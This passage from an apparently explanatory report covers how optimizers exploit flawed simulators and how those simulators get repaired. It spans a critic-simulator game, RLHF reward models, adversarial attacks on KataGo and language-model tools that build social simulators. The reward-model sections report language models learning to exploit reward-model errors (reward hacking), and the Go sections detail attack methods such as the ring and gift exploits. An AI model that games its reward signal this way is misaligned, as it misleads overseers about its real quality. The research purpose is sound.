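The bound also requires K to be finite. If the simulated people suddenly change their behaviour at a threshold, two almost identical situations can have very different futures, and the theorem may guarantee nothing.

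### Convergence, averages and coverage

The full algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Collect observations from the real system.
2. Train the critic to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.
3. Adjust the simulator to lower the critic's score.
4. Shift data collection towards the situations where the critic finds the largest errors, and return to step 1.

At the end, it returns the average of the simulators from all rounds.

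Theorem 11 concerns a simplified game in which the second player chooses a distribution d, which sets how often to sample each situation. That player wants to maximize

E_d[one-step error] − λ · D(d, u),

and the model player wants to minimize it. D measures how far d strays from a reference distribution u, and λ sets the penalty for straying. If both players use no-regret methods, the averaged simulator and the averaged sampling distribution approach a saddle point, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Their distance from it is at most the two players' combined regret divided by the number of rounds.

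A saddle point need not have a small error. The tax simulator with an elasticity of 0.65 has the smallest worst-case gap its model class allows, and that gap is still 0.10. The guarantee also covers only the averages. Individual simulators may keep oscillating from round to round, so a modeler would have to combine them, for example by picking one at random for each simulated step.

The assumptions are harder to meet with neural networks. Standard no-regret guarantees require a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's loss is highly non-convex in its parameters. The theorem also assumes that the second player can sample any situation, but a real policy has to reach a situation before it can observe what happens there.

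The value gap also depends on coverage. Theorem 10 limits the gap to γKκ times the sum of the average critic score and an allowance for the critic's own inaccuracy, where κ is a coverage ratio like the one in Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Their theorem needs coverage only for the one alternative policy being compared, but Theorem 10 needs it for every policy of interest in every round. The algorithm is meant to improve coverage by seeking out errors, but Theorem 10 assumes good coverage and Theorem 11 does not prove that the algorithm achieves it.

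### Accuracy in sensitive regions

Dann and colleagues first tried the algorithm on an agent that has to cross a square. A wall divides the square, with one narrow gap where a strong wind pushes the agent downwards. The agent rarely entered the gap when it explored at random, so the first simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic gave its highest scores to the wall and the windy area, and the next rounds collected more data there. The final simulator reproduced the wind.

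They then used five control tasks, such as a hopping robot and a two-legged runner. In each task, they marked sensitive regions where the motion changes abruptly, for instance when a foot touches the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The initial data contained few observations from these regions. The baseline fitted a simulator to the initial data alone, while the game could also collect observations from any situation. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over five runs.

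| Task | All situations: baseline | All situations: game | Sensitive regions: baseline | Sensitive regions: game | Reduction in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times |
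| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times |

The game reduced the error in the sensitive regions on all five tasks, but the baseline received no new data. Any extra observations in those regions would probably have produced some of the improvement, however the modeler chose them. For HalfCheetah, the runner, the error fell by almost the same factor everywhere, which suggests that some of the improvement came simply from having more data.

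On Pendulum, the repairs cut the error in the sensitive region by more than half but raised the average error by 38%. The sensitive region can have made up no more than about a tenth of the test situations, since otherwise its error alone would have pushed the baseline's average above 0.055. The error in the remaining situations therefore rose by over a third. This may be a good tradeoff for training a policy that has to handle extreme movements. A tax modeler who concentrated repairs in the same way might get better predictions for a 90% rate but worse ones for the small changes that governments usually make.

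Giving too much weight to observations from high-error situations also made training less effective. In a separate test on Hopper, the researchers capped the extra weight these observations could receive. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a maximum weight of 3 and 0.119 with a maximum of 10. The higher maximum kept only a third of the improvement over the baseline, and its results varied much more between runs.

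### A new planner in the finished simulator

The next experiment comes closest to testing a repaired simulator with a fresh optimizer. Dann and colleagues used each method to collect a million steps of data from a standard physics environment, which stood in for the real system. They then used an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm to train a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator, and measured how well the policy did in the original environment.

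The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching a target with a jointed arm. New policies trained in the game's simulators came close to the best possible score on all four. The baseline's simulators were trained on data from a reward-seeking agent, and policies trained in them failed on every task except balancing the pole. A reward-seeking agent soon collects most of its data from a few high-reward situations, which may have left the simulator inaccurate in the situations a new policy meets while it is still learning.

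The comparison does not isolate the effect of the search target, because the training losses also differed. The baseline fitted its simulator by maximum likelihood, whereas the game trained its simulator against the critic while collecting data. According to the appendix, however, the final simulator was a second model, which the researchers fitted to the same data with a logarithmic loss much like the baseline's. This makes the data the more likely explanation for the difference in results, but a clean test would change only what the agent searched for. Using the second model also means that the comparison did not test the averaged simulator that the theorems describe.

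### The same game with reward models

Reward models, which are learned stand-ins for human judges, have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model then trains to get high scores from it. The language model can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that this also happens in longer conversations. A language model trained by talking to a simulated patient exploited the same patterns in the reward model as it did when writing single replies.

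Dann and colleagues apply their objective to RLHF by replacing the real system with people's true preferences and the simulator with the reward model. The policy player should then find the language model whose reward-model score is furthest from the score people would give it. They argue that repeated rounds of RLHF are an attempt to optimize this objective.

The procedure the paper outlines differs from its objective in one respect. Nobody can calculate the reward model's error without asking people, so the policy player maximizes the reward model's score instead, and people then judge its answers. This is the usual reward-seeking search, which tends to miss answers that the reward model underrates. The paper includes no experiments with language models.

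### Error-seeking search on reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for a reward model's errors without asking people about every answer. They trained a language model to produce answers that this reward model scored above average and a second one scored very low. A large disagreement suggested that the first model was wrong.

In a test with 128 prompts, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. An attempt succeeded if the target scored one answer above another and the larger model ranked them the other way. Error-seeking search succeeded on 99% of the training prompts, with four attempts at each. A language model that had trained for too long on the target's score succeeded on 8%. Its answers often had only minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, and were not necessarily worse than before.

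The repairs suggest that some of the other errors matter, although the low success rate of reward-seeking search could mean that an ordinary language model would not run into most of them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined.

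Bukharin and colleagues trained a new error-seeking model against each repaired version, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded. That is better evidence than replaying old exploits would give, but the search misses any error that both reward models share, and it looks only for overrated answers. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final language model worse. They suspect that the reward model overfitted because the examples were too similar.

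### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured what happens when the attacker seeks reward and the retraining continues for several rounds. They again used a simulated judge, this time a reward model with 7 billion parameters, so they could measure every policy's true score. The reward model being repaired had only 70 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. Each round had three steps.

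1. The current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on these preferences.
3. They trained the language model for 6,000 steps to maximize the new reward model's score.

They ran four rounds, usually with eight repetitions, and tested the results on 2,000 other instructions. They also varied which data the reward model learned from, how they combined old and new reward models, and where the language model started each round.

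The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, language models that moved far from their starting point received negative scores from the judge. By the fourth round, those that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. In every round, the distributions of the two sets of scores also drew apart again as the language model moved further from its starting point, which the average scores did not fully show.

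Keeping the preferences from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest preferences did worse, as did training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Averaging the old and new reward models also did not work as well as keeping the data. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, however, using the lowest score from any round's reward model worked nearly as well as the best method.

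The starting point of the language model mattered just as much. Restarting from the original model in every round gave the most reliable results. This resembles training a fresh attacker, because nothing learned from an earlier reward model carries over. When training instead continued from the previous round's language model, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the judge did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had kept learning from new data, so repairing the reward model is not enough to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Starting from a blend of earlier models gave steady improvement on average but could not rescue the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

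Wolf and colleagues also explain why their loop is not guaranteed to converge. Convergence guarantees in performative prediction assume that behaviour changes only moderately when the model changes. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy the best one.

### When retraining reinforces the error

Retraining on a reward-seeking policy's output can even make errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows this with a small example. A policy chooses ten numbers, and the true value of its choice is highest at one point. The reward model is a small neural network that learns from the policy's last 50 choices, with five new ones added each round. The policy first moved towards the best point, but then drifted away as it exploited errors in the reward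 model. The new data came from wherever the policy had drifted, so retraining reinforced the errors.

This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values. A larger one could improve results substantially, which is consistent with the view that a persistent failure calls for a better model class. The short memory may also partly explain why the outcome was so much worse than in the four-round experiment, where the best method kept all the data.

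Gauthier and colleagues propose changing what the policy maximizes. If r is the reward model's score for an output and U is its true value, they add a correction proportional to

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the appeal of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones, so the policy also has a reason to produce outputs that expose pessimistic errors. In the small example, the corrected policy reached the best point.

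That version requires the true value U, which the reward model is trained to estimate. In a test with a small language model, a correction that used the simulated judge's preferences won 63% of comparisons with standard retraining, excluding ties. A version that estimated the correction from recent changes in the reward model's own scores won 55%.

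## Go programs retrained against their attackers

Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds of retraining. Researchers studying the board game Go ran a similar contest for nine rounds, trained new attackers against the retrained program, and recorded how much computing power each side used. Their experiments show how well a repair holds up against an optimizer other than the one that prompted it.

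In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

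### How the attackers learned to win

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

1. Start with a random network as the attacker and a weak early version of KataGo as the opponent.
2. Let them play many games. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
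3. Train the attacker on its own moves only, while KataGo stays fixed.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search, and return to step 2.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker had left a few stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo used, the stones prevented it from scoring that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days, equivalent to 20 days on one V100 graphics processor.

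Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. After that, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one exploited a different weakness. It won every game against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It took 2,223 GPU-days to train, over a hundred times as many as the first, partly because it also had to learn to beat KataGo with search.

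The new weakness involved stones that form a ring. The attacker builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group in time, but for most of the game its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

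The attacker itself loses to amateurs, but a Go expert on the team learned its method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

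### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the new network for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

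Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this defence for another year. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but it lost to two new ones. One captured rings, as the original had. The other started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings, and it learned the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

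KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, with no wins in 200 games, and the other attacker's had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of its games against the May network.

For the second defence, the researchers ran their own training loop. In each round, a copy of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the copy stopped improving, they trained the attacker against it. After nine rounds, the copy could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

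The repairs also appear to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the repaired one when both had 4,096 visits.

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but an attacker still beat it by capturing rings.

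The table compares the earlier attacks with the new ones. The number of visits the defending network used is in parentheses, and the last column gives the extra training that turned an existing attacker into the new one.

| Network | Win rate of earlier attack | Win rate of new attack | Extra GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 293 |
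| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent | 59% (4,096) | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 409 |

Retraining largely closed the exploits that KataGo had practised against. Each time, a new search found another, and for the three KataGo networks the extra training used less than 4% of the computing power that had gone into the network. Apart from the gift attack, the new exploits were all variations on the ring. They look much alike to a human, and somebody who can defend against one can probably defend against them all. The networks apparently learned each variation more or less separately.

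The ban on early passing generalized much better. Wang and colleagues checked that their second attacker never won through an early pass. The ban was a structural repair, and it worked because someone could state exactly when passing is safe. The researchers note on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that they could patch the passing exploit by hand but that the ring exploit is harder to defend against.

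### Later Go programs

These results are for networks from 2024 and earlier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Their networks played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from that attacker's games. The mixed network lost 24% of these games, and a purely convolutional one lost 70%.

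Neither network had trained on the attack, so the improvement came from the design. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker, and the vision transformer had also done well against the original attacker before losing to a new one.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge rings. Ju and colleagues trained both of these networks on a million human games instead, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Self-play may therefore not be the only cause, although this network was probably much weaker than KataGo and could have lost for other reasons.

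KataGo's training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since released transformer networks, and that these misread complicated fights less often. There seems to be no published test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

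### What a fresh attacker measures

Coletta and colleagues tested their retrained market models by replaying an old exploit, which only shows whether the patch works against that exploit. The May 2024 KataGo network would have scored almost perfectly against a replay of the 2023 attacks. Measuring how easily somebody could find another exploit requires a newly trained attacker.

The result depends on how hard the attacker tries, so it needs a stated budget. Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as

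min compute(A), over all attackers A that win at least a share q of games.

This is the smallest amount of computing power that can train a successful attacker, provided the attacker uses no more computing power per move than the program does. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the computing power used to train the attacker. Because nobody can try every way of training one, a failed attack does not show that the minimum is higher.

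The nine-round loop shows how stopping after a failed attack could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the repairs had worked. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once KataGo had 16 or more visits, but the attacker from round nine beat all the earlier networks, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first method that partly worked.

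The budget should also state where the attacker started. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of extra training, or 0.7% of what KataGo's own training had used. Including the earlier training the attacker inherited, the figure is 9%. The smaller figure is more relevant to a modeler who can reuse the planner from the previous round, and the larger to one who must start from scratch.

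The compute used to train an attacker can be a misleading measure of how hard its target is to exploit. The attacker for the December 2023 network needed 1,098 extra GPU-days, almost four times as many as the attacker for the May 2024 network. But when both played the December network at 65,536 visits, the attacker trained for the May network won more often, by 35% to 27%. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference in compute to a slower training schedule and bad luck.

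### Varied attackers

Testing against several attackers gives a more reliable measurement than testing against one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. Most of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were not among the strongest against another. An attacker with settings chosen for the old model may therefore do badly against the repaired one even if other settings would succeed.

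A different starting point for the attacker's training can also lead to a different exploit, but it doesn't always. The gift attack came from training that began with an attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. But when Tseng and colleagues used the same starting point against the network from the nine-round loop, the attacker learned to capture rings.

It is less clear how much varied attackers help with the repair itself. The nine rounds brought some improvement. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the original network, while two new attackers, trained without access to the networks from earlier rounds, won only 4% and 5% against the final network. At 512 visits, however, the new attackers won 81% and 91%. The nine rounds were also a poor test of variety, because each attacker continued from the one before and all of them captured rings.

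Better evidence comes from other games. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), agents in a coin-collecting game became more robust to two types of attack after training against adversaries. The adversaries had to remain rational because an unrestricted one stopped collecting coins, which ruined the game for everyone without revealing the other agent's weaknesses. Both types of attack came from the same family of methods as the training, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would handle an unfamiliar attack.

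Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, which would require a way to find them with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for many different situations where an agent goes wrong, rather than training a new attacker. MADRID resembles the method that Chérel and colleagues used to map the outputs of their flocking model. Tseng and colleagues also suggest finding training methods that generalize from a few examples, since adding more variations of the ring attack had not been enough.

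### Differences from simulated people

KataGo's developers can repair it by having it play on from a difficult position, because the rest of the game shows which stones survive. Simulated taxpayers, unlike KataGo, are models of people, so a tax modeler can't learn how real people respond to an 80% rate by running the simulation for longer.

The attacker gains only when KataGo loses, so it keeps looking for mistakes, whereas a planner may get a high score from a policy that really works. A government can also rule out extreme policies in advance, but an attacker in Go can use any legal move.

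Finally, the rules of Go define what counts as a failure, whereas a tax modeler has no such rulebook. KataGo's early pass was a loss under the rules it had trained on, even though many human players would not regard it as a real defeat. Wang and colleagues still had to check that their attacker was exploiting a particular weakness and was not just a better player, and its losses to amateurs confirmed this.

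These differences make repairs easier to judge in Go, but retraining still failed to generalize there. That failure is a reason to distrust a retrained simulator that has only passed replays of old exploits, but it is weaker evidence against structural repairs. In the tax example, a correct formula for sheltering income applied at every rate above 50%, so the modeler did not have to teach the simulated taxpayers about each rate separately.

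## What repairs cost in time, data and judgement

Adding tax shelters to the tax simulator fixed its predictions at every rate, but someone had to find the fault and write the new rule. Modelers seldom publish how long such work takes. Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005), in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, kept a record while they ran twelve recommended tests on a published model. The model uses stocks and flows, as World3 does, to simulate blood and other fluids inside the skull after a brain injury. The table gives the hours spent on each test and the researchers' cost-benefit rating for it.

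| Test | Hours | Result | Benefit for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | Under 1 | Output very sensitive to the length of the time step | Very high |
| Extreme conditions | 9 | Limits beyond which the model is unreliable | Very high |
| Larger and smaller patients | 2 | Many design changes needed | Very high |
| Structure | 2 | Still credible with a pulsing blood pressure | High |
| Units | 1 | Missing conversions, and scaling factors with no real meaning | High |
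| Boundary of the model | 2 | No fault | High |
| Parameter values | 5 | Values adjusted to match reference data | Medium high |
| Abnormal conditions | 5 | Rule for blood leaving the veins too simple | Medium high |
| Surprising behaviour | 5 | An unexpected result that proved correct | Medium high |
| Match to patient records | 12 | Several insights and changes | Medium |
| Use in a new study | 15 | Wrong response to a changed breathing rate | Medium |
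| Sensitivity analysis | 37 | Few insights and no changes | Low |

The tests took about 96 hours in total, though some of the figures are estimates. Sensitivity analysis used more than a third of that time. Wakeland and Hoarfrost varied one parameter at a time by hand and watched five outputs, because they learned more about the model that way. A computer could do the runs much faster, so sensitivity analysis's low rating may apply more to the manual method than to the technique in general.

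Wakeland and Hoarfrost advise modelers with little time to try extreme conditions and different patients. Their results list the extreme-condition tests as low cost, but the tests took nine hours, which is a medium cost on their scale. If rated medium, these tests would rank equally with the checks of parameter values. Wakeland and Hoarfrost also judged the benefits subjectively, on a single model, and call the study extremely preliminary.

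Extreme-condition tests come closest to what a planner does, since both push a model beyond its usual range. But the 96 hours do not cover every repair, because the model still responded wrongly to changes in breathing rate when the researchers published their results.

### Language models that write and repair simulators

*SOCIA* (Hua, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which language models do most of the building and repair of social simulators.

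1. A language model reads a description of the task and the available data. It drafts a brief that specifies the simulated people, how they interact and how to score the results.
2. Experts correct the brief until they approve it.
3. A language model writes the simulator's code.
4. The system runs the code and compares the output with reference data.
5. A language model explains which parts of the code caused the errors and how to change them, using notes from the last three rounds.
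6. A language model rewrites the code, checks that it runs and returns to step 4.

The cycle stops when the score no longer improves. The system tries to minimize

ℓ(o, Y) + λ Σ max(0, cⱼ),

where ℓ measures the distance between the simulator's output o and the reference data Y. Each cⱼ is positive if the code breaks a rule, such as running without errors, and λ sets the penalty.

The researchers tried SOCIA on three tasks. The first was to predict the star ratings shoppers would give new products. The second was to simulate how mask-wearing spread among 1,000 people, with a public health campaign starting on day 10. The third was to predict where residents of Japan would go the next day, in normal times and during the pandemic.

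SOCIA had the lowest error on seven of the eight measures. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.54 stars on average, compared with 0.57 for the next best method. On mask-wearing its error was 0.22, slightly higher than the 0.20 of G-Sim, a method that specializes in fitting parameters. These margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A language model helped generate the mask-wearing data, so this task tests whether SOCIA can recover artificial behaviour, not how well it predicts real people.

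The experts' contribution was easier to detect. Without their review of the brief, the error on mask-wearing rose from 0.22 to 0.39. With the review but no rounds of repair, it rose to 0.50. Across the three tasks, removing the review increased the error 60 to 70% as much as removing the repair cycle did. Hua and colleagues do not report what SOCIA cost to run.

### Separating parameters from structure

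A wrong parameter and a missing behaviour can produce the same error in a simulator's output. A language model that cannot tell them apart may rewrite correct code when changing one number would have been enough. *SOCIA-EVO* (Hua, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2026) therefore handles parameters and structure separately. In each round, a language model writes the simulator's structure and a program that tunes its parameters. An ordinary numerical search then finds the best values for that structure. A language model examines the remaining errors only after this search, so it can attribute them to the structure with more confidence.

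The helicopter theorem also supports the rule that a modeler needs a better class of models if the best one in the current class still fits badly. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) applies this reasoning to simulated people built from language models, whose behaviour depends on prompts, personas and memory as well as on numbers. It proposes comparing successive designs by the best fit to the data that each can achieve under any of its permitted settings.

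SOCIA-EVO also keeps a playbook of past repairs. Each entry describes a fault, its suspected cause, a proposed fix and the measures it should improve. In one entry, the fault was that simulated residents made 6.7 visits a day when real ones made 7.8. The code chose a number of visits but dropped any left when the day ran out, so the proposed fix was to shorten the gaps between visits.

If the relevant measures improve by more than 3% after a repair, the system counts a success, and if they worsen by more than 3%, it counts a failure. It estimates the reliability of an entry with s successes and f failures as

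(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

A new playbook entry starts with a reliability of one half, and one failure lowers it to a third. The system selects entries by their reliability, the severity of the fault and how long they have waited. Selection matters because the language model did worse when it received the whole playbook.

SOCIA-EVO matched or beat six rivals on all eight measures. Its scores can't be compared with SOCIA's, because the researchers changed the tasks and some of the measures. For example, the mask-wearing task now had 100 people. SOCIA-EVO's error on that task was 0.07, but it rose to 0.54 without the numerical search and to 0.41 without the experts' review. Without the review, SOCIA-EVO would have done worse than every rival on all three tasks. The rivals had no such review, so SOCIA-EVO's lead may be due in large part to the experts.

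Each round took 30 to 50 minutes, about 25 of them spent waiting for the language model. A full run of six or seven rounds cost $1.50 to $2.00 in language-model fees. Hua and colleagues describe the experts' review as brief but do not include it in the cost.

Most of the improvement came early. In the first three rounds of repair, the system usually resolved more than 80% of the faults it had diagnosed, but on the mobility tasks that share later fell below half. Repairs that helped one measure began to harm another. When the system predicted pandemic travel, its error in trip distances fell from 6.57 in the first version to 0.53 in the fifth, then rose to 2.73 in the seventh. Language models newer than GPT-5.1, which was used here, might diagnose the later faults better. The choice of model mattered, since one open model did better than GPT-5.1 on mask-wearing and another barely improved.

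### Repair without a planner

SOCIA and SOCIA-EVO correct a simulator where it differs from data. Neither runs a planner or searches for exploits, so they automate only part of the loop. The original tax simulator fitted the government's records perfectly, so SOCIA-EVO would have found nothing to repair and left the 80% exploit in place.

The pandemic test is also easier than it sounds. The task was to predict pandemic travel from normal travel, but the system was instructed to tune its parameters on the first 80% of each resident's 2021 records before predicting the last 20%. A tax modeler in the same position would already have data on how people respond to the new tax.

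A planner could supply the missing challenge. If the failure at 80% were added to the records, the numerical search would no longer find a good fit, and a language model might then suggest tax shelters. This combination is promising but untested, and it still requires a real measurement. Hua and colleagues add that strategic interaction among agents may require better memory and reasoning than their system has. This limitation is serious for policy because many exploits depend on how people try to get around a rule.

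### Searching for a better structure

A modeler can also search for structural repairs without having a language model write code. One way is inverse modelling, which starts from an observed outcome and looks for a model that produces it. *Structural Sculpting* (Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz, 2025) applied this to a simulation of Dutch households deciding whether to buy solar panels. At each step, the simulation runs a list of functions, such as updating what households know about the panels or letting them talk to neighbours. A genetic algorithm added functions from the original list, removed them or swapped their order, and compared the resulting adoption curve with records from twelve provinces.

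With about 140 billion billion possible structures, the researchers made 20,000 runs on a supercomputer, and only 444 produced a curve that changed over time. In the rest, the new order usually caused an error or stopped adoption. Almost 60% of the 444 fitted all twelve provinces well enough to pass the researchers' cut-off.

The search replaced one model with many, and the data could not show which was right. Three of the best-fitting structures were 6, 16 and 17 changes away from the original, and one left out random encounters between households. The test was also lenient, because the comparison could stretch or compress time to align the curves. Each structure had only two runs, and at least one produced a changing curve in one run and a flat line in the other.

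Schubotz and colleagues want domain experts to judge which structures are plausible, and present the method as an addition to modelling with stakeholders. The method also cannot invent functions, so if nobody had written a rule for tax shelters, no rearrangement of the tax simulator would add one. A planner could help narrow down the candidate structures by finding a policy for which they predict very different results. A measurement under that policy would rule out some of them.

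### The cost of one round

None of these studies timed a complete round of the planner's loop, but some of them give figures for parts of it.

| Part of the round | Published figures | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Under 30 seconds per score in World3; about 300 to 1,100 GPU-days for a new Go attacker | A choice of score and permitted policies |
| Diagnosis | 1 to 2 minutes per language-model call in SOCIA-EVO | A check that the explanation is right |
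| Judging the exploit | None | Evidence of how real people would respond |
| Repair | 10 to 15 minutes of code generation per round in SOCIA-EVO | Knowledge of behaviour that the data do not show |
| Recalibration | 1 to 25 minutes per round in SOCIA-EVO, including simulation | Data from policies similar to the exploit |
| Retesting | The cost of another optimization, plus any trial with people | Volunteers or a real policy trial |

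Writing and tuning the code now clearly take little effort. Other recent systems automate more of the tuning. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model receives the information an experienced modeler would consult, including the meaning of each parameter and the results of earlier attempts. It proposes new values with a short written reason. *CityReal* (2026) describes a language model that compares a simulated city with population statistics and edits the instructions given to groups of simulated residents. Both methods need target data, as SOCIA does.

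The resources needed for optimization, and therefore for retesting with a fresh optimizer, depend on the simulator. They are likely to be greater when the simulated people relearn their behaviour.

There is no published estimate of how long it takes to judge an exploit. The nearest figure is the five hours that Wakeland and Hoarfrost estimate they spent on surprising behaviour. In one run, the pressure in the skull and the volume of blood in the veins rose together, although until then they had always moved in opposite directions. After thinking it through, the researchers concluded that the model was right and their expectation was wrong. They could reason from how blood flows, whereas a modeler who doubts a simulated response to a new tax may have to observe people.

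Those observations are likely to remain hard to collect. The main investment game experiment used 2,508 participants to test one planner, and observing people over a tax year takes a year, however fast the code runs.

Good judgement can reduce the number of observations a repair needs. In the tax example, the modeler asked advisers about the missing income and so did not have to measure a new rate every round.
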